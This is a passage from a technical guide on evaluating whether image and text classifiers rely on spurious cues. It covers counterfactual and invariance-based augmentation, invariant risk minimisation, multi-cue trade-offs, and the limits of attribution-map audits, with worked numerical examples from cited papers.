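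After edits to beam direction, the separate classifiers recognised the new direction in 99.6% of images but the original fluid status in only 72.6%. After edits to sex or age, they recognised the original fluid status in 81% to 83%. Some of the edits may therefore have altered the signs of disease. The composition check can also serve as a control, because any flips it causes come from the generator.

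A generator may have learned the same correlations as the model under test. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that text-guided editors rely on associations in their training data, so a small edit can cause unintended changes. In *RoentMod* (2025), for example, adding one disease to chest X-rays also shifted classifiers' predictions for diseases that had not been added. The classifiers may rely on spurious cues, or the editor may have added signs of the other diseases.

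The classifier that checks the edits can be biased too. In *PRISM* (2025), a classifier continued to predict medical devices after the editor had removed them, probably because devices and fluid around the lungs often occur together. The classifier used for checking should be trained on data without the suspect correlation.

Human editors can also miss part of the range of possible changes. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) give an example in which 10% of reviewers are sarcastic. These reviewers write in a positive tone when they dislike a product, and would write in a neutral tone if they liked it. An editor who assumes every positive review is sincere will produce only negative versions, although one positive review in ten should have a neutral version. Mouli et al. prove that invariance to such edits is in general weaker than counterfactual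 invariance. They recommend giving editors all the likely contexts instead of letting them guess one.

### Cues that are partly legitimate evidence

A flip rate of zero is not always the right goal, because the cue can carry some information about the disease. Xing and colleagues note that patients with a lot of fluid around their lungs are less mobile, so staff more often X-ray them lying down, which changes the beam direction. How informative the direction is depends on each hospital's practice. Age is also informative, since an enlarged heart is more common in older people.

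For such cues, the developer can specify how much influence is justified. Suppose the odds of an enlarged heart are twice as high in older patients, and the image is equally informative at any age. Changing only the patient's age from younger to older should then double the odds, which raises a probability of 50% to 67%. A model that raises it to 90% has multiplied the odds by nine, so it gives age far too much weight. This test needs calibrated probabilities and a reliable estimate of the odds at the hospital that will use the model.

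For other cues, it is unclear what it means to remove the cue while keeping the label. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested words that predict whether a film review is positive. They had enough examples to test 13 such cues across two datasets, and removing these words had almost no effect on BERT. They explain that sentiment words express the label itself and are not spurious. But the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the rewritten reviews must have expressed it in other ways. The result shows that BERT did not depend on those particular words, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment words in general.

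## Training with counterfactual and invariance-based augmentation

Developers can also add edited inputs to the training data so that a suspect cue no longer helps predict the label. Using such data is evidence about the training process, not the trained model. How strongly it suggests a low flip rate depends on what the editors changed and what they left unchanged.

### Two kinds of edited copies

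Counterfactual augmentation changes the content that determines an example's label and changes the label to match. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example from natural language inference. The first sentence describes a lady beside her two children, who are eating pizza. The second says that the children are eating something, so the label is "entailment". An editor replaces "eating" with "drinking" in the second sentence and changes the label to "contradiction". The other words are the same in both versions, so they cannot explain the new label.

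Invariance-based augmentation changes the suspect cue and keeps the label. For example, a developer replaces the lake behind a waterbird in a photo with a forest and still labels the photo "waterbird". Some papers, including the one by Mouli and colleagues, use "counterfactual" for such edits too, so a safety case should state whether the labels changed.

Chang and colleagues used both kinds on photographs. Let $r$ be 1 for pixels in the object's region and 0 elsewhere, let $\hat{x}$ be the filling, and let $\odot$ mean multiplication pixel by pixel. The edited images are

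$$x_{\text{cf}} = (1-r)\odot x + r\odot\hat{x}, \qquad x_{\text{inv}} = r\odot x + (1-r)\odot\hat{x}$$

One augmentation removes the object and the other replaces the background. A photograph with its bird removed may not belong to any other class, so the researchers labelled it "not a bird" and added the loss $-\log(1-P(\text{bird}\mid x_{\text{cf}}))$.

On test images with random backgrounds, standard training reached 51.5% accuracy. Removing objects with a generative model raised this to 53.3%, shuffling the background pixels raised it to 57.1%, and doing both raised it to 58.2%. Covering the objects with tiles of background, instead of filling the space with a generative model, lowered accuracy to 46.5%, below standard training.

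### What a developer can claim

Suppose a training set has 500 X-rays with pneumonia, 450 of them with a hospital tag, and 500 healthy ones, 50 of them with a tag. Invariance-based augmentation adds a copy of each X-ray with the tag removed if it had one and added if it didn't. Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy that keeps its tag status but gains or loses the signs of pneumonia. Either method produces 500 X-rays for each of the four combinations of tag and diagnosis. The developer can then claim that the tag no longer predicts pneumonia in the training data, and can verify this by calculating the tag's utility.

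But the edits may have created another cue. In the invariance-based version, the developer erased tags from 450 films with pneumonia and 50 healthy ones. If erasing leaves a faint smudge, 90% of the smudged films show pneumonia. It is safer to erase the same corner of every film, make two copies of each, add a tag to one copy and train only on these copies.

Even a perfectly balanced training set does not guarantee an invariant model. Chang and colleagues' strongest combination used both kinds of augmentation and a penalty on attribution outside the object. In their test with misleading backgrounds, the probability of the background's class rose by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 10.1 for standard training. Developers therefore still need to run cue-change tests after training.

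Targeted examples have an effect beyond that of extra training. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) studied image classifiers that had learned to associate a small patch with cars. Adding the patch to images of other objects changed 33.5% of these classifiers' predictions, compared with 1.2% for classifiers without the association. Further training on images of other objects with the patch and cars without it corrected the classifiers better than training on a matched set of images without patches. This held in all five runs at the main training budget.

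### Why editing the relevant content can work

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a small linear model to explain the benefit. A hidden factor $z$ influences both the relevant feature $x_1$ and the cue $x_2$, but only $x_1$ influences the label:

$$x_1 = bz + u_1, \qquad x_2 = cz + u_2, \qquad y = ax_1 + u_y$$

The $u$ terms are independent random noise. In film reviews, $x_1$ might be the wording that expresses an opinion and $x_2$ the word "horror", which is more common in negative reviews.

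If a linear regression observes $x_1$ exactly, it gives the cue a weight of zero. If it observes $x_1$ only with measurement error, the cue helps to fill in the missing information. With $a$, $b$, $c$ and the variances of $z$ and the $u$ terms all equal to 1, the weights are:

| Variance of the error in $x_1$ | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
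| 4 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

Kaushik and colleagues argue that a deep network is in a similar position, because it learns an imperfect representation of the relevant content from limited data. An editor who turns a negative horror review into a positive one sets $x_1$ independently of $z$. The cue then has no correlation with $x_1$ or the label, so its weight is zero no matter how large the measurement error is. The same reasoning applies if the label causes the features, although a model trained on unedited data would then use the cue even without measurement error.

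According to the analysis, models should do worse in new settings if noise replaces the relevant words in their training data, and relatively better if noise replaces the other words. The researchers tested this on a sentiment classifier trained on 1,700 film reviews. When noise replaced the words that people had marked as evidence for the label, accuracy fell by about 11% on film reviews and 28.7% on Yelp reviews. When noise replaced all the other words, accuracy fell by about 10% on film reviews but rose by 1.5% on Yelp reviews.

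In natural language inference, replacing the unmarked words did not help in new settings, but it caused losses of only 2.3% to 5.5%, compared with 21.3% to 31.5% for replacing the marked words. These results are consistent with the explanation but do not establish it, and Kaushik and colleagues call the analysis speculative.

### When edits cover only some of the relevant content

A task usually has several relevant features, and editors may change only the most obvious one. Joshi and He showed how this can cause problems, using a model with two relevant features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a spurious cue, $x_s$. Each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The means are $\mu_1$, $\mu_2$ and $\mu_s$ for positive examples and $-\mu_1$, $-\mu_2$ and $-\mu_s$ for negative examples, with $\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2=1$ and $\mu_s=1$.

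Least-squares regression on unedited data gives each feature a weight of its mean divided by 1 plus the sum of the squared means:

$$w_{\text{standard}} = \left(\frac{\mu_1}{3}, \frac{\mu_2}{3}, \frac{\mu_s}{3}\right)$$

If editors change both relevant features whenever they change the label, the cue drops out:

$$w_{\text{full}} = \left(\frac{\mu_1}{2}, \frac{\mu_2}{2}, 0\right)$$

If they change only $x_1$, then $x_2$ stays the same while the label changes, exactly as the spurious cue does. The regression has no way to tell them apart and drops both:

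$$w_{\text{partial}} = \left(\frac{\mu_1}{1+\mu_1^2}, 0, 0\right)$$

These weights imply the following accuracies:

| Training data | Cue as in training | Cue uninformative | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Both relevant features edited | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Only $x_1$ edited, $\mu_1^2=0.5$ | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Only $x_1$ edited, $\mu_1^2=0.25$ | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |

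When the cue is uninformative, partial editing does worse than no editing if $\mu_1^2$ is below 0.5. Joshi and He give a threshold of 0.767 for the squared error, but their proof omits the covariance between the two relevant features. With that term included, the error is $(1-\mu_1^2)/(2(1+\mu_1^2))$, compared with 1/6 for unedited data, so the threshold for squared error is also 0.5.

The partially edited models in the table are still invariant to the cue, but they have lost useful information. A developer could therefore reduce reliance on a cue as intended and end up with a model too inaccurate to use.

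Joshi and He found a similar pattern in a real language model, RoBERTa. They trained it on 1,400 inference examples, either all unedited or half of them edited in a single way, and tested it on several kinds of edit:

| Training data | Test: replaced words | Test: inserted words | Test: negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Half with replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
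| Half with inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Each kind of training edit improved accuracy on the same kind of test edit and reduced it on the others. The negation test has only 80 examples, so its 14-point drop is about 11 examples. Training on replaced words improved accuracy on every kind of edit in a question-answering dataset, so the harm is not universal. The harm also mostly disappeared when the edits made up only 10% of a larger inference dataset. With the dataset size fixed, adding more kinds of edit improved accuracy on a different inference dataset. Developers should therefore keep plenty of unedited data and vary the edits.

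The edits also strengthened the known link between negation and contradiction, probably because people often turn a sentence into a contradiction by adding "not". Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7% on examples that contain a negation word but no contradiction. A developer who cites augmentation should therefore check the utility of every suspect cue in the final training set, including cues the editors did not intend to change.

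### Editors who guess the context

Editors may also miss values of the cue. In the earlier example of sarcastic reviewers, an editor who takes every positive review as sincere never writes a neutral version. Mouli and colleagues call such an editor a context-guessing machine, meaning a person or program that always assumes the most probable value $z$ of the cue for an input $x$:

$$z^{*}(x) = \arg\max_z P(Z=z \mid X=x)$$

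Training data from this editor train the model to treat positive and negative tones alike but don't determine how it responds to a neutral tone. If 10% of reviewers are sarcastic and half of all reviewers like the product, only 5% of reviews are neutral, so this gap might have little effect on the results of an ordinary test. But if half the reviewers in a new market are sarcastic, a quarter of the reviews will be neutral.

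Sampling the context from $P(Z\mid X)$ avoids this, but someone has to know that sarcastic reviewers exist and roughly how common they are.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Another approach needs no edits. Invariant risk minimisation uses training data from several environments, such as hospitals, and looks for a representation of the input for which one predictor is the best in all of them. If $\Phi$ is the representation, $w$ the predictor and $R_e$ the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

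$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar{w}}R_e(\bar{w}\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e$$

Suppose a tag multiplies the odds of pneumonia by nine at one hospital and by 1.5 at another. No single weight for the tag is best at both, so the condition rules out a representation that includes it. The developer needs an environment label for each example but does not have to know that the tag exists.

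The method can fail in several ways:

- If the tag is equally predictive at every hospital, it satisfies the condition.
- Two cues can hide each other. Suppose a tag is strongly predictive and a ruler weakly predictive at one hospital, and the reverse is true at the other. The number of these cues in an image could then be equally predictive at both, although neither cue is stable.
- If one hospital has blurrier images, the best weight for real signs of disease may differ between hospitals, and the condition may exclude them.
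- As with group DRO, the condition has little effect if a large network fits every training example almost perfectly.

Mouli and colleagues also note that invariance across environments can be insufficient without further assumptions. Some extra information is unavoidable because, as *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) explains, two causal models can produce the same training data but differ in which feature is stable. Environment labels, group labels and edits all supply such information, and each needs justification.

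### When suppressing one cue increases reliance on another

Real data usually contain several spurious cues. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for studying what happens when a developer deals with only one of them. The model must distinguish city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. The spurious cues are the background, such as an alley or a forest road, and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue matches the label in 95% of training images, independently of the other, so both cues mismatch the label in only 0.25% of images.

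The researchers measured how many points of accuracy each model lost, relative to its average on data like the training set, when one or both cues were mismatched:

| Training | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
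| Group DRO, labels for both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Chang and colleagues' augmentation | 16.0 | −0.4 | 19.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Group DRO with labels for one cue more than doubled the accuracy loss from the other. The evidence against augmentation is weaker. Li and colleagues count Chang and colleagues' method as amplifying the background cue, but the accuracy loss from that cue rose by only 0.7 points, and the loss with both cues mismatched fell by almost 50 points.

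They left a theoretical explanation to future work, but Joshi and He's linear model already produces the effect. With one relevant feature and two spurious cues, all with means of 1, standard training gives each a weight of 1/4. If the developer decorrelates the first cue from the label, its weight becomes zero and the other two weights rise to 1/3. Reversing the second cue in examples where both cues originally matched changes 24% of predictions before this decorrelation and 42% after it. The second cue's weight still equals the relevant feature's, but the first cue no longer helps to outweigh it.

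Li and colleagues also found a spurious cue in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Many training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark. When they added a similar watermark to all the test images, the accuracy of a common network fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. They then tried augmentations aimed at other cues. Changing image textures reduced reliance on texture, but with this augmentation the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the six-point difference is three images. The UrbanCars results are much better evidence that suppressing one cue can increase reliance on another.

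Last Layer Ensemble, introduced in the same paper as UrbanCars, trains a separate final layer for each type of augmentation. Another classifier estimates which type an input resembles and weights the layers accordingly. The method worked well against both spurious cues in UrbanCars, but the developer has to know the types of cue in advance.

*ExMap* (2024) confirmed the problem, finding that retraining the last layer to correct one UrbanCars cue increased reliance on the other. Later work also tried to remove the need to know the types of cue. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.6%, against 28.4% for standard training and 75.2% for group DRO with labels for both cues. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reached 80.0% by looking for recurring visual concepts without group labels. Last Layer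 Ensemble gets about 91% when both cues are mismatched, so knowing the types of cue still seems to help.

*Peel, Don't Whack* points out that in practice a set of edits covers only some of the cues in the data, and that the models now often used to create and check edits make mistakes. A developer who has suppressed one cue should therefore retest all the other cues on the list.

### Training on many spurious correlations at once

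If a model trained on enough different spurious correlations learned to resist new ones, the developer would not need a complete list of cues. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They collected the correlations from errors on existing benchmarks:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions and kept the 11,225 it got wrong.
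2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious correlations and suggested the cues. Human reviewers accepted 194, such as an umbrella that leads a model to answer "rainy" in visible sunshine.
3. GPT-4o wrote two scene descriptions for each question, with the same correct answer but with the cue in only one.
4. An image generator made ten images from each description, and people checked them.
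5. The researchers kept a correlation if the cue lowered accuracy by at least 30 percentage points for at least one of three models.

This left 124 correlations, each with the original question and ten generated images containing the cue. The last step is a fairly weak filter, because a model that gets half the images right regardless of the cue has a 13% chance of showing such a drop. The chance that at least one of three independent models does is 35%. Human review makes the final collection more credible than this filter alone would, but some correlations may have passed by luck.

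On the original questions, all 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that GPT-4o got wrong. Telling models to watch for spurious features helped, but the best result was only 51.6%.

The researchers then fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on some of the correlations and tested them on others:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama, unseen correlations | Qwen, unseen correlations | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, ordinary questions |
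|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Original questions | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with the cue | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Each test used only about 25 unseen correlations, but gains of around 40 points are too large to attribute to chance. Fine-tuning on generated images lowered Llama's score on ordinary questions by almost 17 points and Qwen's by 14. Adding ordinary questions to the training data recovered about half of these losses but reduced the gains somewhat.

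Yang, Lee and colleagues suggest that the models had depended on shortcuts for part of their ordinary accuracy. The models may instead have learned a new shortcut. In the fine-tuning data, the answer the prominent cue suggests is always wrong, so a model could score well by avoiding the obvious answer. This strategy would also work on unseen correlations, but it would cause errors on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is often right. Testing each model on pairs of images, one where the cue supports the correct answer and one where it contradicts it, would help separate these explanations. Without this test, the results show that the models can learn to resist misleading cues, but not that they have stopped using cues.

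### Generating images for rare groups

A developer can also generate new images instead of editing existing ones. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) do this without group labels. They cluster the training images within each class by similarity, as measured with a pretrained network, and fine-tune an image generator to produce images of a given class and cluster. They then generate as many images as the original dataset contains, favouring rare clusters, and train a classifier on both sets. Finally, they retrain the classifier's last layer on a separate generated set that balances the clusters, in place of the balanced real data that DFR needs.

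SAGE reached worst-group accuracies of 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs with different surroundings. Standard training reached 73.2%, 44.6% and 64.2%. To see what the extra training images contributed, Luo and colleagues also trained networks without the last step:

| Training images | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
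| Original only | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| With generic generated images | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| With images that favour rare clusters | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |

Generic images did not help on Waterbirds or CelebA, presumably because a generator that receives only the class name usually produces typical scenes. Favouring rare clusters added four to six points, though each figure comes from a single run. Most of SAGE's improvement on Waterbirds and CelebA therefore comes from retraining the last layer. On CelebA, retraining on generated images alone raised worst-group accuracy to 82.6%. But the result depends on how many images the developer generates per cluster. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy varied between 84.1% and 88.6%, and a developer without group labels cannot measure it to choose the best number of images.

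Some of the rare Waterbirds clusters, including two with only 25 images each, consisted of birds on mismatched backgrounds. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that others may reflect pose or lighting. A developer who uses SAGE can therefore claim to have added images from rare clusters. To claim that the background no longer predicts the label, the developer would also need background labels for at least a sample of the real and generated images.

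## Running an attribution audit for a named cue

In an attribution audit, the evaluator computes an attribution map for each original image and measures how much of the attribution falls on the suspect cue, such as a hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray. The evaluator has to know where the cue is but, unlike in a cue-change test, doesn't have to edit the image, which could change more than the cue. However, the result depends heavily on the attribution method and its settings.

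### How four common methods produce a map

Before a classifier picks a class, it computes a score $s_c(x)$ for each class $c$. The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the rate at which this score changes with each pixel $x_i$:

$$a_i(x) = \frac{\partial s_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A large gradient at a pixel means that a slight change to the pixel would noticeably change the score. The gradient does not measure the effect of larger changes. Suppose the pneumonia score rises with a tag's brightness up to half of full brightness, then levels off. At full brightness the gradient is zero, although removing the tag would lower the score, a problem known as saturation.

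Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the maps from many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation. The evaluator chooses a baseline $\bar{x}$, an input that is supposed to represent the absence of any features, often an all-black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the image and multiplies it by the difference between the two:

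$$a_i(x) = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s_c(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness. In the saturation example, the path from black to full brightness includes the stretch where the score rises, so the tag receives attribution.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image network instead of the pixels. This layer holds many coarse grids, each recording how strongly some pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values. In a ResNet50, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, so a small tag shares its cell with whatever is next to it.

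### The audit step by step

For a tag that accompanies pneumonia in the training data, the audit goes as follows:

1. Choose X-rays that contain the tag, from healthy patients as well as sick ones, and mark the tag's region $R$ in each.
2. Compute a map for the pneumonia score of every X-ray, whatever class the model predicts.
3. Calculate the share of the total attribution that lies inside the region:

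$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{i \in R}|a_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}$$

4. Repeat the measurement on the same X-rays with a reference model that does not use the tag.
5. Repeat it again with a copy of the suspect model that has random weights. Such a copy has learned nothing, so its share reflects only the image, the network's design and the attribution method.

The class chosen in the second step matters because a tag that raises the pneumonia score may not appear in the map for another class. If the model correctly classifies a tagged patient as healthy, the tag counts against that answer, and a Grad-CAM map for "healthy" may omit it because Grad-CAM discards negative values.

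The evaluator can get a reference model by training the same kind of network on images in which tags are equally common in both classes. A cue-change test should then confirm that this model's predictions don't depend on the tags.

Suppose the tag measures 30 by 20 pixels, which is 1.2% of a 224-by-224 image, and the audit produces these average shares:

| Model | Share of attribution inside the tag |
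|---|---|
| Suspect model | 14% |
| Five reference models | 4% to 9% |
| Suspect model with random weights | 6% |

Even in the reference models, the tag's share of attribution is at least three times its share of the area, perhaps because of its sharp edges. The suspect model's share of 14% is higher than that of all five reference models, which is evidence that it relies on the tag. A share of 8% would not have been evidence of reliance, although it is almost seven times the tag's share of the area. To set a cut-off, the evaluator needs detection and false-alarm rates from models with planted cues.

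The evaluator should also report the total attribution inside the region, because the share depends on everything else in the image. If a tag adds 3 points to the score and the lungs add 1, the tag's share is 75%. If the lungs add 10, its share is 23%, although removing the tag would still lower the score by 3. The evaluator cannot measure the share for a cue that affects the whole image, such as the direction of the X-ray beam.

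A clean attribution map is at most evidence for the invariance claim, though developers usually offer it as evidence for the mechanism claim. These four methods measure how the score responds to the input or to features late in the network. In the earlier example of a network with a separate bird detector for each background, a gradient map will show nothing on the background if both detectors always give the same scores.

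### A false all-clear

Integrated Gradients can miss a cue completely if the baseline already contains it. Suppose a model computes its pneumonia score from two features:

$$f = x_1 + 3(1-x_2)$$

Here $x_1$ is 1 if the lungs show signs of disease and 0 if they don't, and $x_2$ is the brightness of one corner of the film. The corner is black ($x_2 = 0$) with a dark tag and white ($x_2 = 1$) without one. A sick patient's film with a tag is the input (1, 0) and has a score of 4. Removing the tag lowers the score to 1, so the model relies mostly on the tag.

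The attributions depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Attribution to disease | Attribution to tag | Tag's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), all black | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| (0, 0.5), grey corner | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| (0, 1), no disease and no tag | 0 | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| (1, 1), same film without the tag | 1 | 0 | 3 | 100% |

The gradient with respect to $x_2$ is −3 everywhere. With the black baseline, the method multiplies this by $0 - 0$, so the tag gets zero attribution and the model passes the audit. Comparison with a reference model does not help, because the tag's attribution would be zero there too. An evaluator might notice the problem because even a network with random weights gives the tag exactly zero. The input gradient and SmoothGrad both give the tag 75% of the attribution in this example.

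A black baseline causes no such problem for a bright metal tag, but a white one would. When the evaluator has a cue in mind, the natural baseline is the same image without the cue. All the pixels outside the cue then have an attribution of zero, and by completeness the cue's pixels add up to

$$\sum_{i\in R} a_i = s_c(x) - s_c(\bar{x})$$

This is the change in score from removing the cue. The evaluator can get it by running the model on both images, without computing any gradients, so the audit has become a cue-change test and once again needs a convincing edit.

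### Checking that the maps depend on the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution methods respond to what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the original. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method whose maps stay the same in these tests cannot help identify what the model relies on.

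Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed in both tests. Gradient-based SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially when the labels were random. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without a trained model. A map that neatly traces a lung or a bird is therefore not evidence that the model uses it.

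Randomizing the top layers scrambled the signs of the Integrated Gradients attributions, and their rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. But the correlation between absolute values stayed high, and people could still make out the bird in the picture. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the map keeps some of the image's structure. In an audit that uses absolute values, a bright tag on a black baseline can therefore get a large share of the attribution from a network that has learned nothing. This is the main reason to include a model with random weights in the audit.

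The outcome of these tests also depends on the images. *Sanity Checks* mostly used pictures of a single object, where a trained and an untrained network may highlight nearly the same area. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On those images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed, because its maps differed from those of an untrained network. An X-ray with a tag resembles these images, so evaluators should run the check on their own task instead of relying on a published list of good methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the same two tests to object detectors, which would suit the earlier stop-sign example.

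Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the model and still highlight the wrong parts of the input. People can also manipulate attribution maps to hide a cue.

### What the impossibility results rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit for attribution methods that are complete and linear. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the other features.

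Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether small changes to a feature affect the score, and decides from the attribution alone. Let sensitivity be the lowest chance of flagging any model that responds to such changes, and specificity the lowest chance of clearing any model that does not. For every possible decision rule,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin flags 50% of the responsive models and clears 50% of the others, and no rule is guaranteed to do better than this kind of guessing. For example, a rule guaranteed to flag 90% of the responsive models is guaranteed to clear at most 10% of the others.

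Three simple models illustrate why. Each adds a function of a tag's brightness to the rest of its score. The tag's brightness is 0.8, and the baseline is 0.

| Contribution to the score as brightness rises from 0 | Attribution to the tag | Change in score from brightness 0.7 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls to −1 at 0.6, then rises by 5 per unit | 0 | 1 |
| Rises to 1 at 0.5, then stays there | 1 | 0 |

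The first two models have the same attribution but respond differently to small changes. The third responds to small changes exactly as the first does, but its attribution is different. Completeness only requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the image and at the baseline, and a flexible model's output can vary in any way between those two points.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the evaluator is asking about, and that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions like those in the table. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption. For linear models, most attribution methods give the right answer.

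The first assumption limits what the theorem implies about a named cue. In the table, the attributions of 0, 0 and 1 equal the changes in score from removing the tag, because the baseline is the absence of the tag. The theorem does not apply to questions about that change. But in a real image, the usual baseline removes everything else too, and features interact. If the score is $x_1x_2$ and both features equal 1, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives each feature 0.5, although removing either one would lower the score by 1.

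The theorem is also about the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks than for the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output changed by an unusually large amount. They then tried to predict this from the size of the attribution. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and SmoothGrad did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

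In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel, while an audit adds up the values of hundreds of pixels in a tag and compares the total with that of a reference model. The results therefore give reason to distrust individual values in a map, but they do not measure how well such an audit works. Comparing models helps only if the suspect and reference models are alike apart from their use of the tag. This assumption is plausible when both are the same kind of network trained on nearly the same data, and it is the sort of additional assumption that the theorem shows to be necessary.

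Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many changed inputs. If the score cannot change faster than a known rate $L$, then $n$ random changes to one feature, each of size up to $\delta$, will detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs are enough for a probability above 90%. For ten pixels that can all change independently, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number at roughly 20,000. An evaluator who has named the cue can avoid most of this search, because running the model with and without the tag takes two runs per image.

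### What a stability guarantee covers

Some attribution methods now come with statistical guarantees, which a developer might cite in a safety case. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, start from an explanation that selects the most important parts of an image. They mask everything else and record the model's prediction. The explanation is stable if the prediction stays the same when they uncover a few more parts. In one of their examples, the selected parts of a photograph were enough for a network to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but uncovering three more changed the prediction to "coral reef".

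Hard stability with radius $r$ means that uncovering any $r$ or fewer additional parts never changes the prediction. Soft stability uses the stability rate $\tau_r$, the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. To estimate it, Jin and colleagues draw $N$ additions at random and count. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

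$$N \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

This requires 738 samples for a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence. If the evaluator only wants to show that at most 5% of additions change the prediction, 59 samples without a change are enough, by the same calculation that gave 59 test images for an accuracy of 95%. Jin and colleagues describe this as certifying hard stability, but a few additions may still change the prediction. The method works with any model and attribution method.

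The guarantee concerns the explanation, and a model that relies entirely on a spurious cue can have perfectly stable explanations. If a network diagnoses pneumonia whenever it detects a tag, an explanation consisting only of the tag has a stability rate of 100%, because uncovering parts of the lungs does not change the diagnosis.

A stable explanation that leaves out the tag is also weak evidence. Suppose an evaluator divides an X-ray into 64 squares and the explanation selects 16 of them, all in the lungs, while the tag fills one of the other 48. With a radius of 3, only about 6% of the possible additions include the tag, so the stability rate could be about 94% even if uncovering the tag changed the prediction every time. If the tag supports the class the model already predicts, uncovering it may not change the prediction, and the rate could be 100%.

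### Weld radiographs and diffraction patterns

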